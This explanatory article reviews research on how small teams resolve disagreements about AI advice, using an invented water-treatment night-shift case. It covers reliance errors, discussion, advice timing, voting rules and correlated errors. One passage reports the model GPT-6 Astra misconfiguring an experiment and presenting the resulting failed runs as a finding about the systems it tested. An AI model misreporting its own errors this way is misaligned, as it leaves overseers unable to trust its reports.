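# How small teams resolve disagreement over AI recommendations

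## What a contested AI recommendation is, and why teams need a procedure

A contested recommendation is advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that at least one team member wants to follow and at least one other wants to reject or delay. Small teams here have two to about seven members, such as a flight crew, a surgical team, or a control room shift. The term does not apply when everyone doubts the advice, because the members do not disagree with each other.

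In an invented case, a supervisor, an experienced operator and a junior technician run the night shift at a water-treatment works that draws from a river. An AI system combines readings from the river sensors with weather and flow data, and at two in the morning it advises closing the intake because the readings resemble a chemical spill. The works can run on stored water for some hours before pressure in the town starts to fall. The supervisor and the operator want to close the intake. The technician, who cleaned one of the river probes at the start of the shift, disagrees and suspects that the readings reflect a change in the probe rather than in the river.

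The outcome depends on a rule that the three may never have discussed. The intake closes if they decide by majority vote or the supervisor decides alone, but it stays open if action needs everyone's agreement or any one member can halt a step. A team without an agreed rule still ends up using one, probably rank, and settles on it mid-argument, when each member can see which rule favours their own side. The intake stays open while the three argue, so until somebody acts, a delay has the same effect as rejecting the recommendation.

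### Two ways to be wrong

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. The team closes the intake although the river is clean, and the works uses up its stored water because of a faulty probe. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right. The team leaves the intake open, and the spill enters the works.

Researchers count these errors in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice and every rejection of right advice. Another ten counted only the cases in which a person's own first answer differed from the AI's, because agreement may be coincidence. The difference matters less for a contested recommendation, because somebody on the team already disagrees with the AI. In a yes-or-no dispute, at least one member has the right answer from the start, and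 the team has to work out which answer that is.

Three measures of accuracy help in judging how it selects. Suppose the AI at the works gives a verdict on each of 100 nights, and a spill arrives on 10 of them.

| | AI advises closing | AI advises staying open |
|---|---|---|
| Spill (10 nights) | 8 | 2 |
| No spill (90 nights) | 18 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, here 72 of 90, which is also 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The system advised closing on 26 nights and was right on 8 of them, so its PPV is about 31%. If spills arrived on 50 nights in 100, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 80%. A supervisor who knows only that the system is "80% accurate" could badly underrate the technician's doubts,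 because spills are so rare that most alarms are false.

The same measures apply to the team's final decisions. A team that relies too heavily on the AI lowers its specificity when it follows a false alarm and its sensitivity when it follows a false all-clear.

### Why reducing one error often increases the other

Making people warier of the AI can reduce over-reliance, and making them more willing to follow it can reduce under-reliance. But if they cannot tell good advice from bad, the first change also leads them to reject more good advice, and the second leads them to accept more bad advice.

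*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of faked videos. When AI advice contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The paper then worked out what would have happened if a second person, who had not seen the advice, had broken the tie. That person would have sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The tie-breaker would therefore have sharply reduced under-reliance on the AI but increased over-reliance.

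Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues apply to their data, separates two things that these percentages mix: how well someone distinguishes right advice from wrong, and how readily they accept advice of any kind. The usual measure of the ability to distinguish is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right advice followed, F is the share of wrong advice followed, and z converts a share into a distance along the normal curve. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell the two apart. For the people who saw the advice, H is 0.34 and F is 0.20, which gives a d′ of about 0.43. For the independent tiebreaker, H is 0.71 and F is 0.53, and d′ comes to about 0.48. These are pooled averages, so the calculation is rough, but the two figures are close. Nearly all of the change lay in how readily the deciding person came down on the AI's side.

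The change still improved decisions overall. It gained 37 percentage points where the AI was right and lost 33 where it was wrong, and the AI was right in roughly 21 of every 34 disagreements. If the AI had been wrong in most disagreements, the same change would have made decisions worse.

Changing the display can have a similar effect. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that assessed both photographs and specifications. Some saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The extra detail made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but less likely to override wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Trying to make people more careful has not worked much better. *To Rely or Not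 to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of doing this for a language model's answers, including a disclaimer, on 400 participants. They reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve reliance overall.

The trade-off is common but not universal. In the used-car experiment, written explanations also made people more likely to follow correct advice, and the fall in overriding wrong advice, from 40.0% to 37.7%, was too small to distinguish from chance. Information that separates good advice from bad would improve both rates, and the technician at the works has some of it. A procedure that sends somebody to check the probe can help the team judge this alarm better, whereas one that only counts votes, or raises the number of votes needed, makes the team more or less willing to follow alarms in general.

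The two errors also differ in severity. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, treats over-reliance as the more serious one, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, while a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That reasoning holds where ordinary practice is a safe fallback. At the works, the AI's advice is a warning and ordinary practice is to keep the intake open, so wrongly rejecting the advice could well be the worse mistake.

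### How AI advice differs from a colleague's opinion

If the operator had raised the alarm instead of the software, the other two could have argued with the operator, and an inquiry could later have asked the operator to account for the alarm. Nobody can hold an AI system responsible like this. Berger and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping people in the decision, since a human expert can answer for a choice legally and ethically. How to divide responsibility among those people remains unsettled. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) lists this among the questions that existing ethical and governance frameworks were not designed to answer.

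The reasons behind the advice may also be hard to inspect. Mishra and colleagues point out that a system that merges several kinds of data may base its conclusion on only one of them without any sign of this in the output. The alarm at the works could depend almost entirely on the probe that the technician cleaned, and the screen would look the same. The AI's stated confidence may not help much either. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied quiz teams with AI teammates and found that, when the humans and the AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's reported confidence did little better than chance. The AI teammates ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current systems may do better.

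A flaw in an AI model can also recur whenever similar data arrive, at every site that runs the same software, whereas a tired colleague may not repeat tonight's mistake tomorrow. Asking the model again is therefore a poor substitute for asking someone else. One example comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI tried its own staff's tasks on leading models. The model GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment but set too low a text limit for the systems it was testing. As a result, 22% of the runs could return no answer, and the model presented these failures as a finding about the systems' abilities.

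The advice can still be good. AI now matches and sometimes outperforms skilled people at diagnosing illness, forecasting geopolitical events and detecting misinformation. Hong and colleagues found that the leading models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that require judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

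### Where the evidence comes from

Airline crews have the longest record of training for disagreement in a small team. Crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to use everyone's information and to question the person in charge, grew out of a workshop NASA held in 1979 after a series of accidents in which authoritarian captains had played a part. Its early target was the authority gradient, the difference in rank or status that makes it hard for a junior team member to object. The technician at the water works faces a steep gradient, because two senior colleagues and the AI take the opposing view. CRM later widened from the behaviour of individual pilots to the coordination of whole crews, and then to catching errors and managing threats. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), several of them airline captains and CRM trainers, acknowledge that the evidence for its benefits is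 limited. Two large reviews found that trainees valued the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but neither could determine whether it made organisations safer. Many first officers still hesitate to speak up. Aviation resembles the water works in its small crews, short deadlines and clear chain of command, but most of its record concerns challenges to a human captain. The 2026 paper, *Whither CRM?*, treats training crews to challenge and verify AI outputs as a task for future CRM.

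Intelligence analysts face a slower version of the problem. They work from incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence and often disagree, but a decision-maker still needs a single judgement from them. Two failures did much to shape the field: Israel did not foresee the attack of October 1973, and the United States wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons. In response, agencies made disagreement a more formal part of their work by assigning people to argue the other side, using structured analytic techniques (step-by-step methods for testing a judgement) and putting dissents in writing. These practices suit a team that has days to decide, but they are hard to evaluate because the truth may emerge years later or never. The disputed judgement also usually comes from colleagues rather than a machine.

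Research on human-AI teaming deals with AI advice directly. Shaikh and Eppich adopt a definition of a human-AI team as at least one person working toward a common goal with at least one agent that has some autonomy in its decisions, adaptation or communication. They open with a case much like the one at the works, in which members of a surgical team in 2030 disagree over an AI system's suggestion during a brain operation, and they say the science of such teams is in its infancy. They cite a finding that people in human-AI teams tend to fall back on brief, task-focused exchanges, so information may go unshared because nobody asks for it. Most experiments on AI advice, including the used-car study, put one person in front of one AI, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. These experiments are good evidence of how individuals treat advice, but only indirect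 evidence of how three experienced colleagues settle a dispute about it.

### The procedures and the standards for judging them

A small team can settle a contested recommendation, or at least handle it, in these ways:

- open discussion, with the AI's advice shown before or after members form their own views
- a vote, equal or weighted, or a requirement of consensus
- a decision by one designated person, or by a fixed rule
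- arbitration, which passes the disagreement to one or more people outside it
- a challenge rule, which gives junior members set steps for questioning the decision
- a stop rule, under which a single objection halts the action
- an appointed objector, either a person or a language model
- a dissent record, with or without a route for taking the matter above the team

Many of these can be combined. For example, the works could let the supervisor decide, give the technician the right to halt the closure for ten minutes, and log the objection whatever the outcome.

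Procedures should be compared first on accuracy, counting both kinds of error and weighting each by how much harm it would do in that setting. How much speed matters depends on the time available. A procedure that takes an hour may suit an analyst's report but be useless when a spill is a few minutes upstream. Cost includes any extra person's time, training, and unnecessary stoppages. A procedure should also bring out knowledge that only one member holds. For example, a two-to-one vote at the works would close the intake without anyone having mentioned the probe.

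## Open discussion, and when the AI's advice is shown

Most teams handle a contested recommendation by talking until somebody gives in. At the water works, the supervisor, the operator and the technician would argue about the alarm and hope to agree, with no rule for settling the matter if they don't. Since talking requires no setup, another procedure is worth adopting only if it works better.

There is less research on such discussions than the number of papers about "human-AI teams" suggests. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) audited 78 papers from that literature, comparing their claims with the arrangements they had studied. Only 23 of the papers had several people working together as peers. In 27, the team was one person and one AI, and 14 of those still used terms such as teamwork or coordination for their results.

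### Groups followed the AI more than individuals did

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of individuals and groups using AI advice. The researchers recruited 326 people online and asked them to predict whether real criminal defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. Each defendant's profile appeared beside the yes-or-no prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that several US states have used. 93 participants worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups. The groups discussed each case in a chatroom and could move on only when everyone had chosen the same answer.

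| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Groups rejected good advice less often and accepted bad advice more often, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Putting these averages into the d′ formula gives about 0.24 for groups and 0.26 for individuals, so discussion made people more willing to accept predictions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The algorithm was right for 56.7% of the defendants in the pool, so a group could have done about as well by copying it every time without discussion.

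The groups may have followed the algorithm more often partly because of how individual choices were combined, rather than because members persuaded each other. Only 49 of the groups had three members. The other 43 had two, because the third had dropped out or stopped taking part. If each member had followed the algorithm as often as the solo participants did, trios had gone with their majority, and divided pairs had gone with the algorithm, the groups would have accepted about 77% of right predictions and 65% of wrong ones. The real groups accepted 76% and 68%. The calculation assumes that members judged independently and that every case was equally hard, so the close match may be partly luck. But it shows how a group can follow an AI more often without anyone making a good argument for it.

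The chat logs show some groups giving way like this. One participant wrote, "Since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This is a poor way to settle a dispute about whether to trust the AI. The AI's answer has probably already swayed whoever sided with it, so using it again to break the tie counts the same evidence twice.

Discussion did have effects that don't show up in average accuracy. Individuals judged 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white defendants correctly, while groups judged 57% and 59% correctly. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they overruled a wrong prediction, but when a decision turned out to be correct, group members gave the algorithm a larger share of the credit than solo participants did. Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members differed in how they weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge followed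 the algorithm less than like-minded groups, but were no more accurate.

The participants were anonymous strangers who earned 40 cents for each right answer, and the algorithm's predictions came without explanations. Experienced colleagues using an AI that answers questions might talk quite differently. The figures also include cases in which nobody disputed the prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about contested recommendations.

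### Puzzles and forecasts

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite pattern. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot with prewritten answers, 13 right and six wrong. The first nine were all correct, to build trust. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and the rest worked face to face in teams of four. (The paper reports six teams, although its statistics imply seven.) Students working alone got 69% of their final answers right, about the same as the chatbot's 68%. Teams got 75% or 79% right, depending on when they saw the chatbot's advice, and were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one.

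An obvious explanation is that people can prove the answer to a puzzle. A student who has spotted the rule behind a row of numbers can explain it to the others, who can then see why a wrong suggestion from the chatbot doesn't fit. Nobody can prove what a defendant will do in the next two years, so a group that disagrees has little to go on except how confident its members are, how many hold each view, and the algorithm's prediction.

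The results only partly fit this. Some teams discussed each puzzle before they saw the chatbot's answer, so we can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the advice. Combining their members' private answers, weighted by confidence, gave 38 errors in 76. The teams made 32 errors after a minute's discussion and 19 after seeing the chatbot's advice. If one student with a proof were usually enough to correct a team, discussion should have helped more, though a minute leaves little time to prove anything.

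The two experiments also differ in ways unrelated to proof. Natali and colleagues had every student answer privately before seeing the chatbot's suggestion, whereas participants in the reoffending experiment saw the algorithm's prediction from the start. That alone could explain why the students were harder to mislead. Natali and colleagues also counted a team as misled only if its first answer had been right, while Chiang and colleagues counted every acceptance of wrong advice. And six or seven student teams is a very small sample. The explanation based on proof is plausible, but testing it would take an experiment that gave groups both kinds of task, with and without private answers first.

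The alarm at the water works falls between a puzzle and a forecast. Nobody on shift can prove that the river is clean, but the technician can take a sample by hand and compare it with the probe's reading. A team arguing over a forecast should look for a part of the question that it can check.

### Private judgement first

Each member should write down an answer, how sure they are, and their main reason before seeing the AI's advice, or at least before hearing the other members. Once the supervisor has said "close it", the technician has to contradict both a superior and a machine, and may decide that the probe was probably fine. If the technician had written a note first, the doubt about the probe would already be on record. Private answers also show whether the team disagrees. Without them, a member who would have objected may drift toward the advice before noticing a reason to object.

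Most of the evidence for having members answer first is indirect. Chiang and colleagues found that many groups opened their discussion with the algorithm's prediction, which became the starting point for everyone's view. But they did not test groups whose members answered first, and Natali and colleagues had everyone answer first, so neither experiment isolates the benefit of answering first.

Answers that members form in private can also become harder to change. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* They used a hidden profile, a task in which members can find the right answer only by sharing what each alone knows. Students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six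 weaknesses. But the facts that all members received made the best candidate look weak. Another 24 of the 40 facts went to one member each, and a team had to pool these to see who was best.

All-human teams of three mentioned 58% of the shared facts but only 39% of the unshared ones. Only seven of the 25 teams chose the right candidate, about as many as would have by guessing. Discussion seldom produced a new answer. In 23 teams, including six of the seven that chose correctly, at least one member had, before the discussion, already favoured the candidate the team chose.

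This is less damaging in a yes-or-no dispute, where members have already proposed both answers. It still suggests that members should write down facts as well as verdicts and read out the facts first, because a team that starts by comparing verdicts is in effect counting votes.

Structured preparation may also help. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT had some participants reflect with a chatbot before joining one of 391 small-group discussions. The chatbot asked about their views without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality than those of people who had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected unaided. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. The two gaps are similar, which suggests that telling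 people to think first achieves little unless something structures their thinking. However, the index rates how people argue, so a high score doesn't mean that a group reached the right answer.

### Early or late advice

After members have recorded their own views, the team still has to choose whether to see the AI's advice straight away or talk first. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with an algorithm's help. In the first, the researchers varied whether and when teams received the advice. Teams that received it early made better decisions because they adopted it more readily. They also put less effort into making sense of the problem together and working out which factors predicted the outcome.

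The second experiment reproduced these results and varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, early advice lowered the teams' performance. They relied on the advice more and had done less of the thinking that might have exposed its mistakes.

Early advice therefore works much like a general increase in trust, which helps when the AI is reliable. The loss of joint reasoning is a separate harm that may not appear for months. A shift crew that always reads the AI's advice before looking at the sensor data could make good decisions all year and then be unable to recognise when the AI is wrong. The working paper makes a similar point in favour of late advice, which it links to deeper analysis and the team's long-term expertise.

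Natali and colleagues compared the two orders directly, though on a very small scale. Their talk-first teams had a minute to agree on an answer, then saw the chatbot's suggestion and had another minute to settle on a final one. Their advice-first teams saw the suggestion and then had two minutes to talk. The talk-first teams were misled less often by wrong suggestions but kept more of their own mistakes when the suggestion was right. They got 75% of their final answers right, compared with 79% for the advice-first teams.

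Natali and colleagues suspect that the talk-first teams had become attached to their joint answer and had too little time to reconsider it. The advice-first teams began with better private answers (58% right, against 50%), so the gap in final accuracy is weak evidence of which order is better. But reliance shifted in the same direction as in the INSEAD experiments.

If a team can control when it sees the AI's advice, a reasonable sequence is private answers, then the advice, then discussion. This order preserves each member's independent view and shows the advice before the group has time to commit to a joint position. If the AI has a poor or unknown record, or the team needs to keep its own skills sharp, members should talk before they see the advice and leave enough time afterwards to change their minds.

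The three people at the works do not have this choice with an alarm, because they start discussing the river only after the AI has flagged a possible spill. They can still each write down an answer before they talk. Natali and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per puzzle for this, and a team with some hours of stored water can easily spare that time.

A member can also ask a colleague for a second opinion after seeing the advice. Studies have examined how such an opinion changes a person's reliance on an AI recommendation, but Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, point out that these studies did not directly address the pressure to conform. A second opinion is more informative if the colleague has not yet seen the AI's advice. Even then, it may not limit over-reliance. In Berger and colleagues' calculation, an independent tie-breaker increased over-reliance.

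### When the AI takes part in the discussion

So far the AI has only given a verdict, but a chatbot can also join the discussion, answering questions and supplying facts. Zercher and colleagues tested this by adding a chatbot to some of their selection committees, using GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. Some committees had three people and a chatbot with all 40 facts, while others had two people and a chatbot with only the facts a third member would have had. Nobody told the teams how many facts the chatbot had.

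| | People only | With a fully informed AI | With a partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Unshared facts that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Accepted the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

The fully informed chatbot recommended the right candidate and the partly informed one recommended a wrong candidate, so teams could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Zercher and colleagues attribute this to whether people could confirm what the chatbot told them. At least one team member had read each fact that the fully informed chatbot supplied. The partly informed chatbot had facts that nobody else had seen, and teams questioned it more and trusted it less. This supports the idea that groups handle advice better when they can check it, but the quality of the advice also differed between the two chatbots, so the study doesn't isolate the effect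 of being able to check it.

Most teams with the partly informed chatbot rejected its recommendation, but there were four candidates, and many of these teams then picked another wrong one. They would have done better to treat the chatbot as a colleague who had only some of the facts, and to combine those facts with their own. Instead they asked for its recommendation about two and a half times as often as they gave it any information.

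Teams at work will usually be in this weaker position. The AI at the water works, for example, has no record that somebody cleaned a probe. If the system accepts typed input, the team should enter that fact and ask whether the advice still stands. If it does not, the team should find out which readings the alarm depends on, so that they can take the cleaning into account in their discussion. A newer model would probably reason better than GPT-3.5 did, but it cannot use a fact that nobody has given it. Researchers have also tried using language models as facilitators to help members bring out such facts, for example in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026).

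Evidence is mixed on how an AI member changes the way humans talk to each other. The hidden-profile teams exchanged more information with a chatbot present. But *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that people spoke less often and more briefly when an AI held one of the roles in a shared control task. The AI talked more than the humans did, and the gap between mixed and all-human teams was wider when the task became harder. The results may differ because the selection committees consulted their chatbot for facts to discuss, whereas the AI in the control task did part of the job itself, so people may have had less reason to speak.

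The tone of the conversation also changes. In *Out of sync* (2026), which followed students working with an AI teammate for five weeks, replies to the AI contained less agreement and less social language than replies to other people. Ratings of the AI's helpfulness could be low even as views of the team's collaboration improved, so a team's opinion of its AI is a poor guide to how well its members are working together. In the two randomised experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), exposure to an AI also affected language, attention and cohesion among the humans.

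The AI's behavior also affects discussion. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed 905 people in three-person chat groups, some of which secretly included one or two AI agents. Agents that kept challenging the others lowered the quality of discussion and psychological safety, people's sense that they could speak up without being punished or embarrassed. Supportive agents improved the quality of discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. Participants were poor at spotting the agents, and the effects did not depend on whether they spotted them. A control room crew would know which member was the AI, so the result applies only partly. Still, a technician who is already nervous about objecting may be less likely to speak if the AI argues with everyone.

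### Several AI advisers

Since models are cheap to run, a team might ask several of them and see whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this on 348 people, each working alone. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The three tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether someone would reoffend, and whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Each AI was right 70% of the time and gave a short written reason.

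Three AIs were somewhat better than one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. There was no reliable change on the reoffending task. Five AIs brought no further gain on any task.

Agreement among the AIs on a panel affected people's behaviour much more than the size of the panel did. The table covers cases from the three-AI panels in which the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

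| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: split 2–1 | Resisted a wrong majority: unanimous | Resisted a wrong majority: split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous AI panel persuaded people whether it was right or wrong, and a single dissenting AI made them more likely to keep their own answer in both cases. This is a trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance. Following unanimous panels helped overall because they were usually right. Some participants treated agreement as evidence, while others described feeling pushed, including one who wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along."

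A panel's unanimous agreement should count for more when its members differ more from each other. The AIs in this experiment were variants of one type of model and had learned from the same 500 cases, so they could make the same mistakes. Three copies of the water works' system would all read the same probe, so their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond the first alarm. A system that used only the weather data and the reports from a monitoring station upstream would be a much better second adviser, even if it were less accurate overall.

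People's accuracy improved on all three tasks after they saw a panel of five AIs split four to one. After a three-to-two split, accuracy did not improve on any task, and confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. These participants worked alone. In a team that already disagrees, a three-to-two split would give each side some AIs to cite, and the members would still need a way to decide.

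## Voting, weighted voting and consensus

When discussion doesn't produce agreement, a team can vote. Each of the three people at the water works would say whether to close the intake, and a rule chosen beforehand would determine the decision from their answers.

Under majority rule, each member gives one answer, and the team adopts the answer that more than half of them gave. Weighted voting gives each member a weight that reflects their reliability, and the team adopts the answer with the larger total weight. Required consensus produces an answer only if everyone gives the same one. Otherwise, the members keep talking or the team falls back on a default, which at the works is an open intake.

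The decision rule affects which errors a team makes, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose three people each recognise 70% of spills and 70% of clean nights, and judge independently.

| Votes needed to close the intake | Spills caught (sensitivity) | Clean nights left alone (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34.3% | 97.3% |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Any one | 97.3% | 34.3% |

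Only majority voting leads to both fewer missed spills and fewer needless closures than a single member deciding alone. When closing the intake requires consensus, the team almost never closes it needlessly but misses about two in three spills, because every member has a veto. A stop rule also gives every member a veto, but by design.

In practice, people who must reach consensus keep talking until somebody gives way, so the result depends on who gives way and why. The table leaves this out because it treats each person's view as fixed. The groups that Chiang and colleagues studied had to agree unanimously, and some did so by adopting the algorithm's prediction.

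### How much each opinion should count

An opinion from someone who is usually right should count for more than one from someone who is often wrong. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out how much more. On a yes-or-no question, the most accurate rule gives each judge the weight

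w = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of such questions that the judge gets right. The result holds if the judges err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the two possible mistakes are equally costly.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A judge who is right 70% of the time is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to say "spill" when there is one as when there isn't. If judges err independently, the team can calculate the odds of a spill by starting from even odds, multiplying by this ratio for each judge who says "spill", and dividing by it for each judge who says "clean". Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the team only has to add up the weights on each side. A judge who does no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero.

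Suppose three operators are each right 70% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, each operator has a weight of 0.85 and the AI has a weight of 2.20. The operators' majority is right 78.4% of the time, so a team that ignored the AI and voted would do worse than one that always followed its recommendation. The table shows what happens when the team considers both the operators' votes and the AI's recommendation.

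| Operators who oppose the AI | How often this happens | Chance that those opposing are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | – |
| One | 41.6% | 4.5% |
| Two | 21.4% | 21% |
| Three | 5.9% | 58.5% |

The three operators have a combined weight of 2.54 against the AI's 2.20, so the team should overrule the AI when all three object. If only two object, they are probably wrong, even though they are a majority of the operators. The better choice is therefore to follow the AI whenever these operators disagree with each other.

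Weighted voting gains little here. The team would be right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. The team can also reach the same decisions without doing arithmetic during a shift, by giving the AI and each operator one vote and letting the AI's side win ties. Shapley and Grofman point out more generally that many sets of weights produce identical decisions, since all that matters is which combinations of people can win.

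Small differences in skill can change which rule is best. In a group of three, majority rule beats following the best member if any two members' weights add up to more than the third's. *Are two better than one* derives this condition from the same formula. Two people who are each right 75% of the time have the same combined weight as an AI that is right 90% of the time. If both people are right only 70% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than following the AI. With both at 80%, the vote beats the AI because it is right 92.8% of the time.

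Weaker judges can still improve a group's accuracy. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best members gives 90% accuracy, a simple majority gives 87.7%, and the best weighted vote gives 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strongest members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

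The assumption of even odds is badly wrong at the works, because a spill arrives on only 10 nights in 100. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of nights with a spill and 90% of nights without one, and it raises the alarm. Spills are rare enough to cancel the full weight of its vote, so the chance of a spill is 50% before anyone else votes. If two operators then object and one agrees with the AI, the chance falls to 30%. If the odds had been even to start with, the chance after the same votes would be 79%.

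A 30% chance of a spill may justify closing the intake. If missing a spill is ten times as harmful as a needless closure, the team should close whenever the chance exceeds about 9%. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) extends the theory to cases like this, in which the decision-maker has reason to favour one answer. The best rule may be a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a rule that requires a larger majority for one answer than for the other, depending on the judges' skill and how harmful each kind of error is. A team should therefore use its vote to estimate how likely a spill is, and decide separately how high that chance must be before it closes the intake.

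### When people make the same mistakes

Three operators who learned the job from the same trainer, or who read the same gauge, don't provide three independent opinions. Suppose they all share one judgement in some fraction of cases and judge independently in the rest, with each still right 70% of the time. In this simple model, that fraction equals the correlation between any two operators' errors.

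| Correlation between operators' errors | Chance that a unanimous objection to the AI is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5% |
| 0.05 | 49.7% |
| 0.1 | 43.7% |
| 0.2 | 36.1% |
| 0.5 | 26.2% |
| 1 | 20.6% |

A correlation of just 0.05 among the operators is enough to make the AI more likely to be right than their unanimous objection, because the objection had only a slight advantage without any correlation. If the AI were less accurate or the operators more skilled, a unanimous objection would still justify overruling the AI at a higher correlation.

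An operator's objection is also weaker evidence against the AI when the two tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, an operator who is right 70% of the time is right in about 21% of disagreements with an AI that is right 90% of the time. In 100 cases, the AI makes ten errors and the operator shares three of them. If the operator relies on much the same data as the AI and shares six instead, the operator is right in only 4 of their 28 disagreements, or 14%.

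*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a related formula for judges who estimate a quantity rather than vote. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, J equally good judges whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth one and a half, and no number of them can be worth more than two.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many pairs of models and found that more accurate models tended to agree more on their mistakes. Two older models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct link between the models. A second opinion from another supplier's model may therefore add less than a team expects.

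A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Pooling worked better in an older experiment, *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), where merging several models' lists of possible diagnoses for 200 written cases improved accuracy. Pooling is more likely to help when the models have similar overall accuracy but fail on different cases.

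Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing judges into blocs, so that opinions may be correlated within a bloc but are roughly independent between blocs. The team finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how accurate that rule is, and then weights each bloc as if it were a single judge.

Weighting the votes can reverse the three-to-one majority against the technician. Suppose the AI is right only 60% of the time just after someone has cleaned a probe, and the supervisor and the operator are just repeating what its screen shows. Those three then count as one opinion with a weight of 0.41, while a technician who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. Leaving aside how rare spills are, the technician is right about 61% of the time in such a dispute.

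### Where the weights come from

The examples so far treat accuracy as known, but a team has to estimate it from past cases. Berend and Kontorovich analysed this problem in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). If a team puts each judge's observed success rate directly into the formula, a judge who has been right nine times out of nine gets infinite weight, and nobody can outvote them. A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting with a prior guess about accuracy. If every accuracy is equally likely at first, a record of nine out of nine gives an estimated accuracy of 10/11, or about 91%.

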